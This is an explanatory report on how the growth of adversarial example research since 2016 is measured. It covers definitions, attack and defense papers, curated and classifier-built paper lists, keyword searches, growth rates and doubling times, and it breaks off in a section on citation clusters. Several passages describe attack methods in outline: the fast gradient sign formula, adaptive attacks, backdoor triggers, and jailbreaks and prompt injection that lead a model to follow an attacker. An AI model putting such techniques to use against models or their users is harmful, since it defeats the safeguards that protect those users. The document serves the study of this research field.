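# The growth of adversarial example research since 2016, measured in papers and citations

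## Adversarial examples and how a research field is counted

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a trained machine learning model give a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Few researchers worked on such inputs before 2016. The best-known public list of papers about them had 13,697 entries when the researcher Nicholas Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from the Waseda University research group that has since continued the list. People who study this growth count the papers, calculate the topic's share of conference programs, compare the number of attacks with the number of defenses, and look at which papers get the most citations.

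The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labeled the original photograph correctly. The researchers then shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet now labeled the panda a gibbon. Later reviews, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprint the picture.

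The formal definition takes an input x with true label y, a classifier f, and some measure D of the distance between two inputs. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if, for some small number ε,

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this form. For images, researchers often let D be the largest change to any single pixel, so ε limits how much each pixel may change. This limit is based on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the true label. A panda image with slightly altered pixels still shows a panda, so any other label is a mistake.

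Finding x′ is cheap. The procedure that trains a neural network computes how the network's error changes with its internal weights, and the same calculus shows how the error changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy does this computation once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error, θ is the weights, and ∇ₓ J lists the slope of J for each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by addition. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and sums the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with ε at 0.007 the sum rises by more than a thousand times the average weight, although no single value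 changes noticeably.

Some definitions don't require the change to be "small", and a count that uses a wider definition will find a larger field. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, said he had coined the term and noted that the community had no standard definition. He argued for a wider one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. If only successful attempts qualified, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100 percent. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, likewise point out that the bounded formula leaves out a visible patch stuck onto an image. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, requires only a modified input that causes "misclassification or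 misbehavior" after deployment.

### Attack papers and defense papers

An attack paper's main contribution is a way to make a model fail, or a demonstration that it fails. A defense paper's main contribution is a way to prevent, detect, limit or certify against such failures. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted more than a thousand cited works along nearly these lines. A separate group held surveys, benchmarks, datasets, and papers that mixed attack and defense with neither dominant. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defense to try as hard as possible to break it, so a good defense paper also contains attacks, which makes such mixtures hard to avoid.

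A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In the panda case, the attacker knows the network's weights, may change each pixel by at most ε, and wants any wrong label. Another attacker might see only the network's outputs, or might need one particular wrong label, for example to pass a face recognition system as a specific employee. Carlini and colleagues describe attack research as the study of adversarial examples "on new domains or under new threat models". By that description, each new pairing of a domain with a threat model could be the subject of another attack paper.

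An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense under test. Some defenses, for instance, insert a processing step that has no usable slope, which the fast gradient sign method needs. This hides the direction of the attack but doesn't remove the weakness. An attacker who knows about the step can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the slopes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe this technique among the common tools in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

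Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the error on ordinary images and the error on adversarial ones, which they kept regenerating as the model changed. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial examples, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9 percent. The trained network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4 percent. Both error rates come from the same one-step method that generated the training examples, so they do not show how the trained network would perform against a stronger attack.

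### Two starting points

Security researchers studied adversarial examples first, in work on spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past simple spam filters while keeping it readable. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, count these messages as the first adversarial examples against such filters.

Security researchers usually cite a 2013 paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, in which Biggio, Corona and colleagues turned from spam to malicious PDF files. They attacked a detector that gives each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious file, they repeatedly changed it in the direction that lowered the score fastest, up to a fixed maximum distance from the original. The possible changes were limited because an attacker can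 add content to a PDF but cannot feasibly remove any. They also considered an attacker who cannot inspect the detector and trains a substitute on similar files. Both support vector machines, a common type of classifier, and neural networks were easy to evade.

In December of the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the phenomenon in deep networks and gave it its name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label, with every pixel kept in its valid range. In the PDF problem, Biggio's group had instead fixed the size of the change and looked for the most confident error. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, Szegedy's group found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, labeled every altered image in one set an ostrich.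 Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data.

By Biggio and Roli's account, Szegedy's group was studying what features deep networks learn, not security, and expected that changing a label would take a visible change to the object or its background. Goodfellow treats the two 2013 papers as concurrent discoveries, with Biggio's published first. Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers also includes the PDF paper among its preliminary readings. The fast gradient sign method followed in December 2014 and replaced Szegedy's slow search with a single computation.

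Most counts begin around 2016 or 2017, largely because there was little to count before then. Biggio and Roli reported more than 150 arXiv papers on defenses and related work in the two years before they wrote. Zhang counted the attack and defense papers cited in 16 systematization papers, which organize and assess earlier research, and found few of either per year until about 2015. The two counts diverged around 2016. When there are only a handful of papers a year, one more can double a growth rate or reverse a ratio. A search for "adversarial example" will also miss most work from before Szegedy's group introduced the phrase.

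Biggio and Roli object to the habit of dating the whole field from 2014. The machine learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and an annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. They are right about the history, so a curve starting in 2016 shows the deep learning phase of an older subject, and it is steep partly because it starts from a low count.

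### Where the papers appear

Researchers in this field first release many of their papers as preprints, usually on the server arXiv, whether or not the papers have passed peer review. Most formal publication then happens at annual conferences, which in computer science carry much of the prestige that journals have in other fields.

The relevant conferences fall into three groups. The main general machine learning conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). Computer vision has CVPR every year, ICCV in odd years and ECCV in even years, so a yearly total for vision depends partly on which of the last two met. Security researchers publish at IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS. Acceptance at any of these conferences means reviewers approved the work. Tramèr and colleagues used acceptance at the three machine learning conferences as a sign that independent readers had found a defense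 interesting and sound.

The security and machine learning communities overlap. Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, gave the 2018 talk cited above at an IEEE S&P workshop, for example. But researchers in the two communities can have different reasons for writing an attack paper, and not every attack paper reports a threat. A security researcher may have a real intruder in mind, while a machine learning researcher may want a worst-case test of a model or a measure of how far its judgments are from a person's. Goodfellow called the small-change setting a toy game, useful for basic research but of little relevance to most practical security.

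When a work appears first as a preprint and then at a conference, the two versions can carry different dates, which complicates counting. Later authors cite the paper by Szegedy's group sometimes as 2013 and sometimes as 2014. The gap is larger for the PDF paper, which came out in 2013 but reached arXiv only in August 2017, so a count by arXiv date places a founding paper four years late. A count that merges several sources must also avoid including the same paper twice. Zhang merged entries whose titles matched after ignoring punctuation and capitalization, but this fails when authors retitle a paper between versions.

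### Four measures

A made-up field of 100 papers, 40 from one year and 60 from the next, is enough to show how the measures differ.

The count is the number of papers on the topic in a given collection and period. Here it rises from 40 to 60, or by 50 percent. It measures research output and how quickly that output is growing, but a topic can grow simply because the research around it is growing.

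To tell whether the topic gained ground on the rest of the discipline, we need its share, which is the number of papers on the topic divided by all papers at the same venue, or on the same server, in the same period. Suppose a conference has 12 papers on the topic out of 400 in the first year and 15 out of 750 in the second. The number of papers on the topic rose by three, but its share fell from 3 percent to 2 percent.

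The attack-to-defense ratio is the number of attack papers divided by the number of defense papers in a collection. It shows which kind researchers publish more of. If the 100 papers comprise 50 attacks, 40 defenses and 10 surveys or datasets, the ratio is 50/40, or 1.25. The ratio is sensitive to labeling. If a second reader moved five borderline papers from attack to defense, it would fall to 45/45, or 1. The ratio also gives every paper the same weight, however influential it is.

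Citation concentration is the degree to which a small fraction of papers receives most of the citations. It helps show whose work other researchers take up. If the 100 papers have 2,000 citations in total and five of them hold 1,200, the top 5 percent have 60 percent of the citations. The overall average is 20 citations per paper, but the other 95 papers average only about 8. If four of the top five are attack papers, attack papers may receive most of the citations even though the field publishes almost as many defenses. The comparison is distorted by age, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. In this field, papers from 2013 and 2014 had a head start of several years on nearly all the others.

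## What counts as an adversarial example paper

Measuring adversarial example research in papers and citations requires first deciding which papers belong to the topic. Some researchers read papers and keep a list. Others search for keywords, use the subject labels in a large database, or train a classifier on an existing list. The largest of the resulting collections has nearly 50,000 papers, more than three times as many as the best-known list.

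### Lists kept by researchers

A paper belongs on Nicholas Carlini's list if it is primarily about adversarial examples or makes extensive use of them, whatever its quality. In late 2019, Carlini described the list as "unfiltered" and said it had more than 1,000 papers; its final count was 13,697. Carlini treats "adversarial examples" as another name for evasion attacks, which target a model after training. The "extensive use" criterion leaves more room for judgment. For example, a study of how networks represent images might use adversarial examples in every experiment without proposing an attack or a defense.

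Peter Lorenz (2024) took the idea and the rule from Carlini. His list also covers only arXiv, though he may add papers from a cryptography server. In an earlier version of the page, Lorenz explained that software added new papers before he had seen them and that he removed the unrelated ones about twice a week. The newest entries on such a list are therefore the least reliable. Until he reviewed it, each new entry carried a probability from a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

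Trustworthy-AI-Group keeps another list on GitHub. According to SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers*, a third-party summary, the group started it after an earlier comprehensive list became unavailable. The list includes Carlini's data up to September 1, 2023, and pays special attention to attacks that transfer from one model to another. The maintainers warn that it may be incomplete and ask readers to email them about missing papers. Lorenz uses Carlini's rule and this group uses Carlini's data, so agreement among the three lists is only weak evidence that any of them includes the right papers.

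Some papers appear more than once in *The Papers of Adversarial Examples*, a hand-sorted list that the index site Ecosyste.ms reproduces, so counting its entries would overstate the number of papers. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* appears under both gradient-based attacks and transferability, and *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* appears twice under adversarial training. The list also has an "Others" section that includes works less closely related to the topic, such as a study showing that image classifiers rely heavily on texture.

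### Keyword searches

A keyword search is quicker, and other people can repeat it. *SoK* (2023), a systematization paper on attacks against network intrusion detectors, searched peer-reviewed work from 2017 onward, mainly in the Science Direct database, for the word "adversarial" combined with terms such as "attack", "defense" and "perturbation". Only 82 records, or 9 percent of the results, were relevant to the review. The review focused on intrusion detection, so many of the rejected records may still have been about adversarial examples.

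A search for "adversarial" also finds papers on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network produces artificial images while another tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this competition during training, which improves both networks. An ordinary GAN paper does not belong in the count because it isn't about altering inputs to make a trained model fail. Adding a second keyword doesn't always exclude GAN papers. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) would match a search for "adversarial defense", but it reviews 289 publications on the use of GANs to detect and reduce security threats.

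Some GAN papers belong in the count, because researchers have used GANs to generate adversarial examples and, in a method called Defense-GAN, to protect classifiers from them. The hand-sorted list at Ecosyste.ms has a category for each use.

Keyword searches also miss papers. A searcher may overlook an important keyword, and researchers may change the words they use, as staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, point out in *New features*.

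### Subject labels in large databases

Large bibliographic databases assign subject labels automatically. OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, uses a trained model to sort papers into about 4,500 topics, according to the science blog archive Rogue Scholar (2025). ETO combines OpenAlex with four other sources, including arXiv, in a corpus of more than 280 million articles.

ETO's *Documentation* says articles are usually labeled by software that converts each article, and Wikipedia articles about each subject, into lists of numbers representing their content, then measures how similar the lists are. In most cases an article counts toward a subject if that subject is among its three highest-scoring ones. ETO calls this "a liberal standard" and notes that it tends to raise the totals. Adversarial machine learning is a recent addition to ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard of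 research trends, and the documentation does not specify which labeling method applies to it.

ETO considers its labels reliable in the aggregate but sometimes wrong about individual articles. Even a few wrong labels can have a large effect on citation data. PapersFlow, a commercial research tool, has a page called *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* that gives a total of 49,180 papers under a topic name OpenAlex also uses. None of the ten most cited is about adversarial examples. They include MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, and *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, a book from 1976. These ten works hardly affect the paper count, but they have about 176,000 citations between them and would distort any measure of citation concentration.

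Human readers also disagree about which papers belong to a subject. When ETO was building a classifier for AI safety research, another subject with unclear boundaries, two people independently labeled each of 256 articles as relevant or not, and agreed on 75 percent of them.

### The Waseda classifier

The group at Waseda University that continues Carlini's list trained a classifier to imitate his choices. It works from word frequencies. For each paper, every word gets a weight called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its basic form is

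tf(t, d) × log(N / n(t)).

Here tf(t, d) is how often word t occurs in paper d, N is the number of papers in the collection, and n(t) is the number of those papers that contain t. Nearly every paper contains "the", so N / n(t) is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. A rarer word such as "perturbation" gets a larger weight.

Logistic regression then turns a paper's word weights x₁, x₂ and so on into a probability:

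p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training adjusts the constants b, w₁, w₂ and so on until papers on Carlini's list tend to get a high p and other papers a low one. The Waseda page shows every arXiv paper since September 15, 2025 with a p of at least 40 percent, a total of 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026. Some of these have a p below 50 percent, so by their scores they are more likely to be off topic than on topic.

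The group reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998 on papers the classifier did not see in training. This means that a randomly chosen relevant paper scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one about 998 times in 1,000. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

That is an excellent ranking, but the AUC does not tell us what fraction of the published list is correct. The answer also depends on the threshold and on how rare relevant papers are. Suppose 20,000 new papers appear, of which 200 are relevant. A classifier finds 95 percent of the relevant ones and wrongly includes 1 percent of the rest:

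- relevant papers included: 0.95 × 200 = 190
- irrelevant papers included: 0.01 × 19,800 = 198

Only 190 of the 388 papers on the list, or 49 percent, belong there. The classifier wrongly includes just 1 percent of irrelevant papers, but there are 99 irrelevant papers for every relevant one. If 2,000 of the 20,000 papers were relevant, the same classifier would correctly include 1,900 papers and wrongly include 180, so 91 percent of the list would be right.

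A classifier with these made-up error rates can still have a very high AUC. If the scores of relevant and irrelevant papers follow two bell curves of equal width, a classifier that finds 95 percent of the relevant papers and wrongly includes 1 percent of the irrelevant ones has an AUC of about 0.9975. The assumed rarity of relevant papers is also realistic, since *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for breaking defenses, narrowed 612,495 arXiv papers to just over 10,000 candidates, or less than 2 percent.

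### One month of the Waseda list

The Waseda list has 226 papers for August 2026, which the table sorts by score. The third column is a rough count, based only on titles, of papers about evasion in the narrow sense (altering inputs to fool a trained model) or defenses against it. This count excludes papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and backdoors.

| Score | Papers | Evasion, by title | Examples of the other papers |
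|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 40 | about 33 | poisoning in federated learning, a backdoor, copying of a model |
| 80–89% | 37 | about 22 | jailbreaks, backdoors, poisoned documents |
| 70–79% | 27 | about 6 | protection against face swaps, a web firewall |
| 60–69% | 25 | about 5 | jailbreaks, quantum machine learning for power systems |
| 50–59% | 42 | about 10 | prompt injection on phones, legal reasoning through self-play |
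| 40–49% | 55 | about 6 | attacks on AI agents, processor telemetry, a resource-allocation game |

Most papers in the top band cover typical adversarial example topics, such as adversarial training, malware that evades detectors, and physical attacks on cameras that detect people. Fewer than one in five papers scoring below 80 percent do. In the lowest band, close to half the titles concern language models or agents built on them. One paper there, scoring 41 percent, proposes an "adversarial" loss for generating better images, apparently in the GAN sense of the word.

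By this narrow reading, about 82 of the 226 papers qualify, a little over a third. Adding up the classifier's scores gives a higher figure. If seven in ten papers with a score of 70 percent belong on the list, and other scores are equally accurate, the sum is the expected number of correct entries, which for August is about 152. Waseda does not report whether the scores are accurate in this sense. The gap may mean that the scores are too high, or that Carlini's list, from which the classifier learned, included a good deal of work beyond evasion. Titles also don't always show what a paper does, which could explain some of the gap.

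Raising the threshold removes errors but also excludes relevant papers. The month's count falls from 226 papers to 171 at a threshold of 50 percent, and to 40 at 90 percent. The 90 percent threshold excludes about 49 of the 82 evasion papers.

A title search would have worse recall. Of the 40 paper titles in the top band, 16 contain no form of the word "adversarial", and only four contain the phrase "adversarial example". Most of those 16 papers are still about evasion, including a robustness benchmark for one type of network and a defense for perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints for recognizing copies of an image.

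### Poisoned data, backdoors and protected pictures

Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the trained model behaves badly, whereas an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged. Carlini equates adversarial examples with evasion, so by that standard a paper only about poisoning does not qualify.

Backdoor papers are harder to classify. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains or poisons a model so that it works normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Like an adversarial example, the triggering input is deliberately altered and produces a wrong output, but the attacker planted the weakness rather than finding it. The reading list *awesome-trustworthy-deep-learning*, which Ecosyste.ms also indexes, puts evasion and poisoning in separate sections and links to a separate collection for backdoors. The Waseda classifier separates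 them less clearly. It gave *Low-ASR Backdoors*, from August 2026, a score of 96 percent, probably because backdoor and evasion papers share much of their vocabulary.

The term "adversarial machine learning" covers nearly all attacks on machine learning. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues uses it for evasion, poisoning, privacy breaches and attacks on language models. Counting papers under this term avoids having to decide which papers are about adversarial examples, but it measures research on attacks against machine learning in general.

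In another group of papers, the person who alters the input does so to protect something. Artists can add faint changes to pictures before posting them, so that a generative model trained on the pictures fails to copy their style. The method comes from adversarial examples but is closer to poisoning, because it acts on training data. A change that stops an already trained face-swapping model from working on a photograph fits the definition of an adversarial example much better. These papers are also hard to label as attack or defense, because the protection is itself an attack on a model. Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr attack the protection artists use, and argue against relying on it, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, which the publications index ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2025.

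### Whether jailbreaks belong

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Carlini's rule does not mention either one, and neither was a research topic in 2016. There are now enough papers on them that including them changes the count substantially.

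The case for including jailbreaks rests on the wider definitions from Goodfellow and NIST, which do not require a small change to the input. If a model should refuse a request for help with a crime, a prompt that gets it to help has caused a mistake. Some of the techniques also carry over. One August paper on the Waseda list, with a score of 65 percent, describes "semantic perturbations" that jailbreak models that can read images. The writer Gwern takes the broad view in practice, listing *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* alongside papers on fooling image classifiers in the website's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*.

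However, the bounded formula, with its small distance ε and true label y, hardly applies to jailbreaks. An attacker can write a jailbreak from scratch, so there may be no original input from which to measure a distance. The correct output also depends on what the developer has decided the model should refuse, whereas the correct label for a picture of a panda does not depend on a developer's policy. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) contrasts adversarial examples in vision and speech, which often rely on changes that people do not notice, with attacks on language models, which mostly exploit meaning and context, for example by asking the model to play a role or by spreading a request over several turns.

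When measuring growth since 2016, it is better to count papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. These papers have multiplied along with the use of chatbots, so a single curve that includes them can keep rising while work on the older problem levels off. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use spreadsheet-like data, suggests that something like this has happened in its area. It reports that publications stabilized after 2021 and that interest in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, may have drawn researchers away. Leaving out the newer papers altogether would hide where that effort may have gone.

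The Waseda list cannot be separated this way because its scores measure similarity to Carlini's list as a whole. Papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection appear in every score band from August. A paper on detecting malicious instructions in text scored 94 percent, while a benchmark for prompt injection scored 41 percent. Moving the threshold would keep or drop these papers based on their wording, not on whether they count as adversarial example papers.

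### How far the total moves

The worldwide total for adversarial machine learning can be estimated from ETO's country table, which does not state it. The table lists 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organization, or 27 percent of the total. Dividing 8,984 by 0.27 gives a total of about 33,300. The percentages are rounded, so 27 percent could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5. Applying the same rounding to the figures for the United States (6,064 articles, 18 percent) and India (3,848 articles, 12 percent) narrows the total to between about 32,800 and 33,500.

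| Collection | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAdvExBench's first filter | arXiv over ten years, selected by a classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Carlini's list | adversarial examples on arXiv, to September 2025 | 13,697 |
| Waseda continuation | arXiv from September 2025 to September 2026, selected by a classifier | 2,806 |
| ETO | adversarial machine learning in English, 2019–2024 | about 33,000 |
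| PapersFlow | "Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning" | 49,180 |

ETO's total is about 2.4 times the length of Carlini's list, although it covers only six years, and the gap would be wider over matching years. ETO counts papers on adversarial machine learning, a broader subject that includes poisoning and privacy attacks. Carlini's rule leaves out papers on those attacks unless they also make extensive use of adversarial examples. If ETO applies its three-subject standard to this topic, it also counts papers that treat adversarial machine learning as a secondary subject.

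ETO also draws on far more publications. Carlini covered only arXiv, while ETO includes journal articles and conference papers that never appeared as preprints. This literature can be scattered. The 53 papers in the review of tabular data came from 46 venues, so someone who followed only arXiv or a dozen well-known conferences could easily miss many of them.

Some features of ETO's method lower its count of papers. ETO excludes articles without an English title or abstract, and its sources can take two years or more to add recent publications. Its software also merges copies of the same article from different databases, though this can fail when a record lacks details such as an abstract.

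Nobody outside ETO can work out how much each cause contributes, because licensing terms prevent ETO from publishing its corpus. A direct test would be to remove the papers on Carlini's list from ETO's 2019–2024 articles and have people read a random sample of the rest. If most of the sample were evasion papers from journals, Carlini's list would be seriously incomplete as a record of the world's research. If most were about poisoning, privacy or GANs, the two totals would be counts of different subjects.

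## How fast the number of papers grew, and in which countries

Researchers posted a little over one adversarial example paper a day to arXiv in 2019, and about eight a day in the year to September 2026. The two rates come from different ways of selecting papers. Most of the increase seems to have come before 2025. The number of papers from China roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while the number from the United States fell slightly.

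### From 1,000 papers to 13,697

In August 2019, Carlini (2019) reported in a conference talk, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, that there were over 1,000 papers and that the number was growing by more than one a day. In a 2021 survey of computer vision research, Akhtar and colleagues reported that over 3,000 attack and defense papers had appeared on arXiv since the preceding survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018. Carlini's list stopped at 13,697 entries in September 2025.

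These figures give average rates between dates, not yearly counts. The 2021 figure of 3,000 papers leaves out those from before 2018, so we have to guess the running total. There were perhaps a few hundred earlier papers, so we assume the total reached 3,500 in the middle of 2021. We also assume that the survey and Carlini counted roughly the same kind of paper.

| Period | Papers added | Papers per day |
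|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to mid-2021 | over 3,000 | at least 2.3 |
| Mid-2021 to September 2025 | about 10,200 | about 6.6 |
| 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 (new selection method) | 2,806 | 8.0 |

The rate in the middle row depends on our guess of when the total reached 3,500. If the true date was six months earlier, the rate is about 5.9 papers a day, and if it was six months later, about 7.5. Either way, researchers posted more than twice as many papers a day in the second period as in the first.

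### Doubling time

If a total grows from N₁ to N₂ over a time t, its average doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁).

From August 2019 to mid-September 2025 is 73 months. With N₁ = 1,000 and N₂ = 13,697, the total grew by a factor of 13.7, and

T = 73 × 0.693 / 2.617 ≈ 19 months.

Since Carlini said "over" 1,000, the true starting total was higher and the true doubling time longer. With a starting total of 1,500 papers, the doubling time would be 23 months.

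An average doubling time of 588 days does not mean that the total doubled every 588 days. Under steady exponential growth, the number of new papers per day is the total multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the doubling time in days. For August 2019 this gives 1,000 × 0.693 / 588, or about 1.2 papers a day, which agrees with Carlini's talk. For September 2025 it gives 13,697 × 0.693 / 588, or about 16 a day, but Waseda University's continuation of the list has 1,004 papers from 15 September 2025 to the end of January 2026, or 7.2 a day. Starting from 1,500 papers in 2019 instead of 1,000 would still give a prediction of about 14 a day for September 2025.

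So growth had slowed well before Carlini stopped. The change of method is unlikely to explain the gap. For that, Waseda's classifier would have to miss more than half of the papers Carlini would have included, but it ranks papers accurately and its threshold is low.

The timing of the slowdown is less certain. Between August 2019 and September 2025, the list gained an average of 5.7 papers a day. If the daily rate had started at 1.2 and risen in a straight line, it would have ended at about 10. The rate recorded afterward was 7.2, which suggests that output leveled off sometime before September 2025. But a classifier that missed a little over a quarter of the relevant papers could also explain this smaller gap, so the evidence against straight-line growth is much weaker than the evidence against exponential growth.

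### Why a cumulative curve keeps rising

Akhtar and colleagues and Waseda University both show the field's growth on a cumulative graph, where each point is the total number of papers published so far. The curve can't fall, even if fewer papers come out each year. Its slope shows the rate of new papers, and readers have to judge by eye whether that slope is changing.

If the total is 16,500 and researchers add exactly 2,900 papers every year, the total will be 19,400 after one year, 22,300 after two and 25,200 after three. The graph of the total rises even though annual output is flat, and the total's growth rate falls from 18 percent to 15 percent and then to 13 percent. If output halved to 1,450 papers a year, the graph would still rise, but half as steeply.

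Flat output also lengthens the doubling time. At eight papers a day, a list of 16,500 papers would take about 5.6 years to double, compared with the 19-month average from 2019 to 2025. Researchers would still be publishing as much as before, so the slower doubling would not mean the field was in decline.

### Month by month in 2026

The Waseda page groups papers by month, which makes short-term changes visible. The last column counts the papers that the classifier considers near-certain matches.

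| Month in 2026 | Papers | Papers per day | Score of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 231 | 8.3 | 45 |
| March | 248 | 8.0 | 56 |
| April | 241 | 8.0 | 51 |
| May | 341 | 11.0 | 68 |
| June | 295 | 9.8 | 70 |
| July | 220 | 7.1 | 50 |
| August | 226 | 7.3 | 40 |

The number of papers rose by nearly half from February to May, then fell sharply by August, so comparing only two months can give a misleading picture of growth. The peak is probably related to conference deadlines, since NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May and many authors post a preprint at about the same time. Doubtful papers near the threshold don't account for the whole peak, because the number of high-scoring papers also rose in May and June. High-scoring papers made up between 18 and 24 percent of the list in every month.

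Computer science as a whole has similar monthly swings. On arXiv, October was the busiest month in both 2020 and 2022, with 79 percent more articles than January in 2020 and 58 percent more in 2022. August was 11 percent below the monthly average in 2020 and 7 percent below it in 2022. If August 2026 was similarly slow, its 226 papers correspond to about 250 in a typical month. The Waseda list averages 243 a month, so the August count is no sign of a decline.

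### The break in September 2025

Adding the two lists gives 16,503 papers, but Carlini chose the papers on one list and a classifier selected those on the other. A graph that joins them should mark September 2025 as a break in the series.

The break matters most for judging whether output is still growing. Waseda's eight papers a day is about a fifth more than the estimated 6.6 a day from 2021 to 2025. But raising the classifier's threshold from 40 to 50 percent removes about a quarter of the papers for August. If other months are similar, the rate would be about six a day, and output would appear to have fallen slightly. If we instead add up the classifier's scores to estimate how many entries are correct, the rate would be about 5.4 a day, again assuming August is typical.

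Waseda could settle much of this by running its classifier on papers from the year before the break and comparing its selection with Carlini's list for that year. If the classifier selected 20 percent more papers than Carlini did, for instance, dividing the later counts by 1.2 would make the counts before and after the break roughly comparable. A fair test would need a classifier trained without that year's papers.

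### Growth of the topic and growth of everything

arXiv itself grew quickly over the same years. It received 13,659 new computer science articles according to its *Article statistics for 2013*, 59,288 according to its *Article statistics for 2020* and 70,084 according to its *Article statistics for 2022*. These figures leave out cross-lists, which are papers from other subjects that also appear under computer science. Computer science articles therefore increased by a factor of 4.3 in seven years, or about 23 percent a year, and then by about 9 percent a year from 2020 to 2022.

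Work on adversarial examples at first grew far faster than arXiv as a whole, so arXiv's general growth can explain only a small part of the increase. In 2013 the topic barely existed on arXiv, and even ten papers would have been less than 0.1 percent of the computer science total. From 2018 to 2021, researchers posted an average of at least 860 papers a year, about 1.5 percent of the 2020 computer science total.

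Artificial intelligence research is a stricter comparison than computer science as a whole, which includes many subjects that have little to do with machine learning. The software vendor MoClaw reports on its blog that arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, language and machine learning together received 17,635 papers in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025. That is growth by a factor of 6.5, or 31 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.6 years. MoClaw gives 2.3 years because it used the rule of 70, which is accurate only for low growth rates.

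MoClaw's totals are less reliable than arXiv's own. Authors often list a paper under two or three of these categories, so adding the categories together may count it more than once. If cross-listing has become more common, the sum will overstate growth. The artificial intelligence category alone grew by a factor of 13, twice as much as the three together, perhaps partly because authors changed how they label their work.

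With that caution, the comparison can be made in two steps:

| From | To | Topic grew by a factor of | The three AI categories grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to mid-2021 | mid-2021 to September 2025 | 2.8 | about 2.8 |
| mid-2021 to September 2025 | September 2025 to September 2026 | 1.2 | about 2.0 |

The second column of factors shows how much AI research would grow between the midpoints of the periods at MoClaw's average growth rate. Adversarial example research kept pace with AI research in the first step but fell behind in the second, and a stricter threshold for the Waseda list would widen the gap. Growth in AI papers has not slowed, since MoClaw counted 147,565 in its latest twelve months.

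Research on adversarial examples therefore grew faster than the rest of computer science from about 2015 until at least 2021. It probably grew faster than AI research in the first few of those years, when it was starting from almost nothing, then grew at about the same rate, and has recently grown more slowly. It could have started to fall behind AI research at any time between 2022 and 2025, because the dated totals are too far apart to show when.

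Using all of arXiv as the baseline instead would make the growth of nearly any machine learning topic look unusually fast, because arXiv also covers slower-growing fields such as mathematics and physics. According to the website TextQuery, arXiv received about 105,000 papers in 2015 and 244,000 in 2024, an average increase of 10 percent a year.

### A check from citation clusters

The dated totals depend on people or software recognizing the topic from a paper's text. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also runs ETO, have used citations instead. Its Map of Science groups research papers into clusters based on the citations between them. Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another, so they end up in the same cluster even if they use different words.

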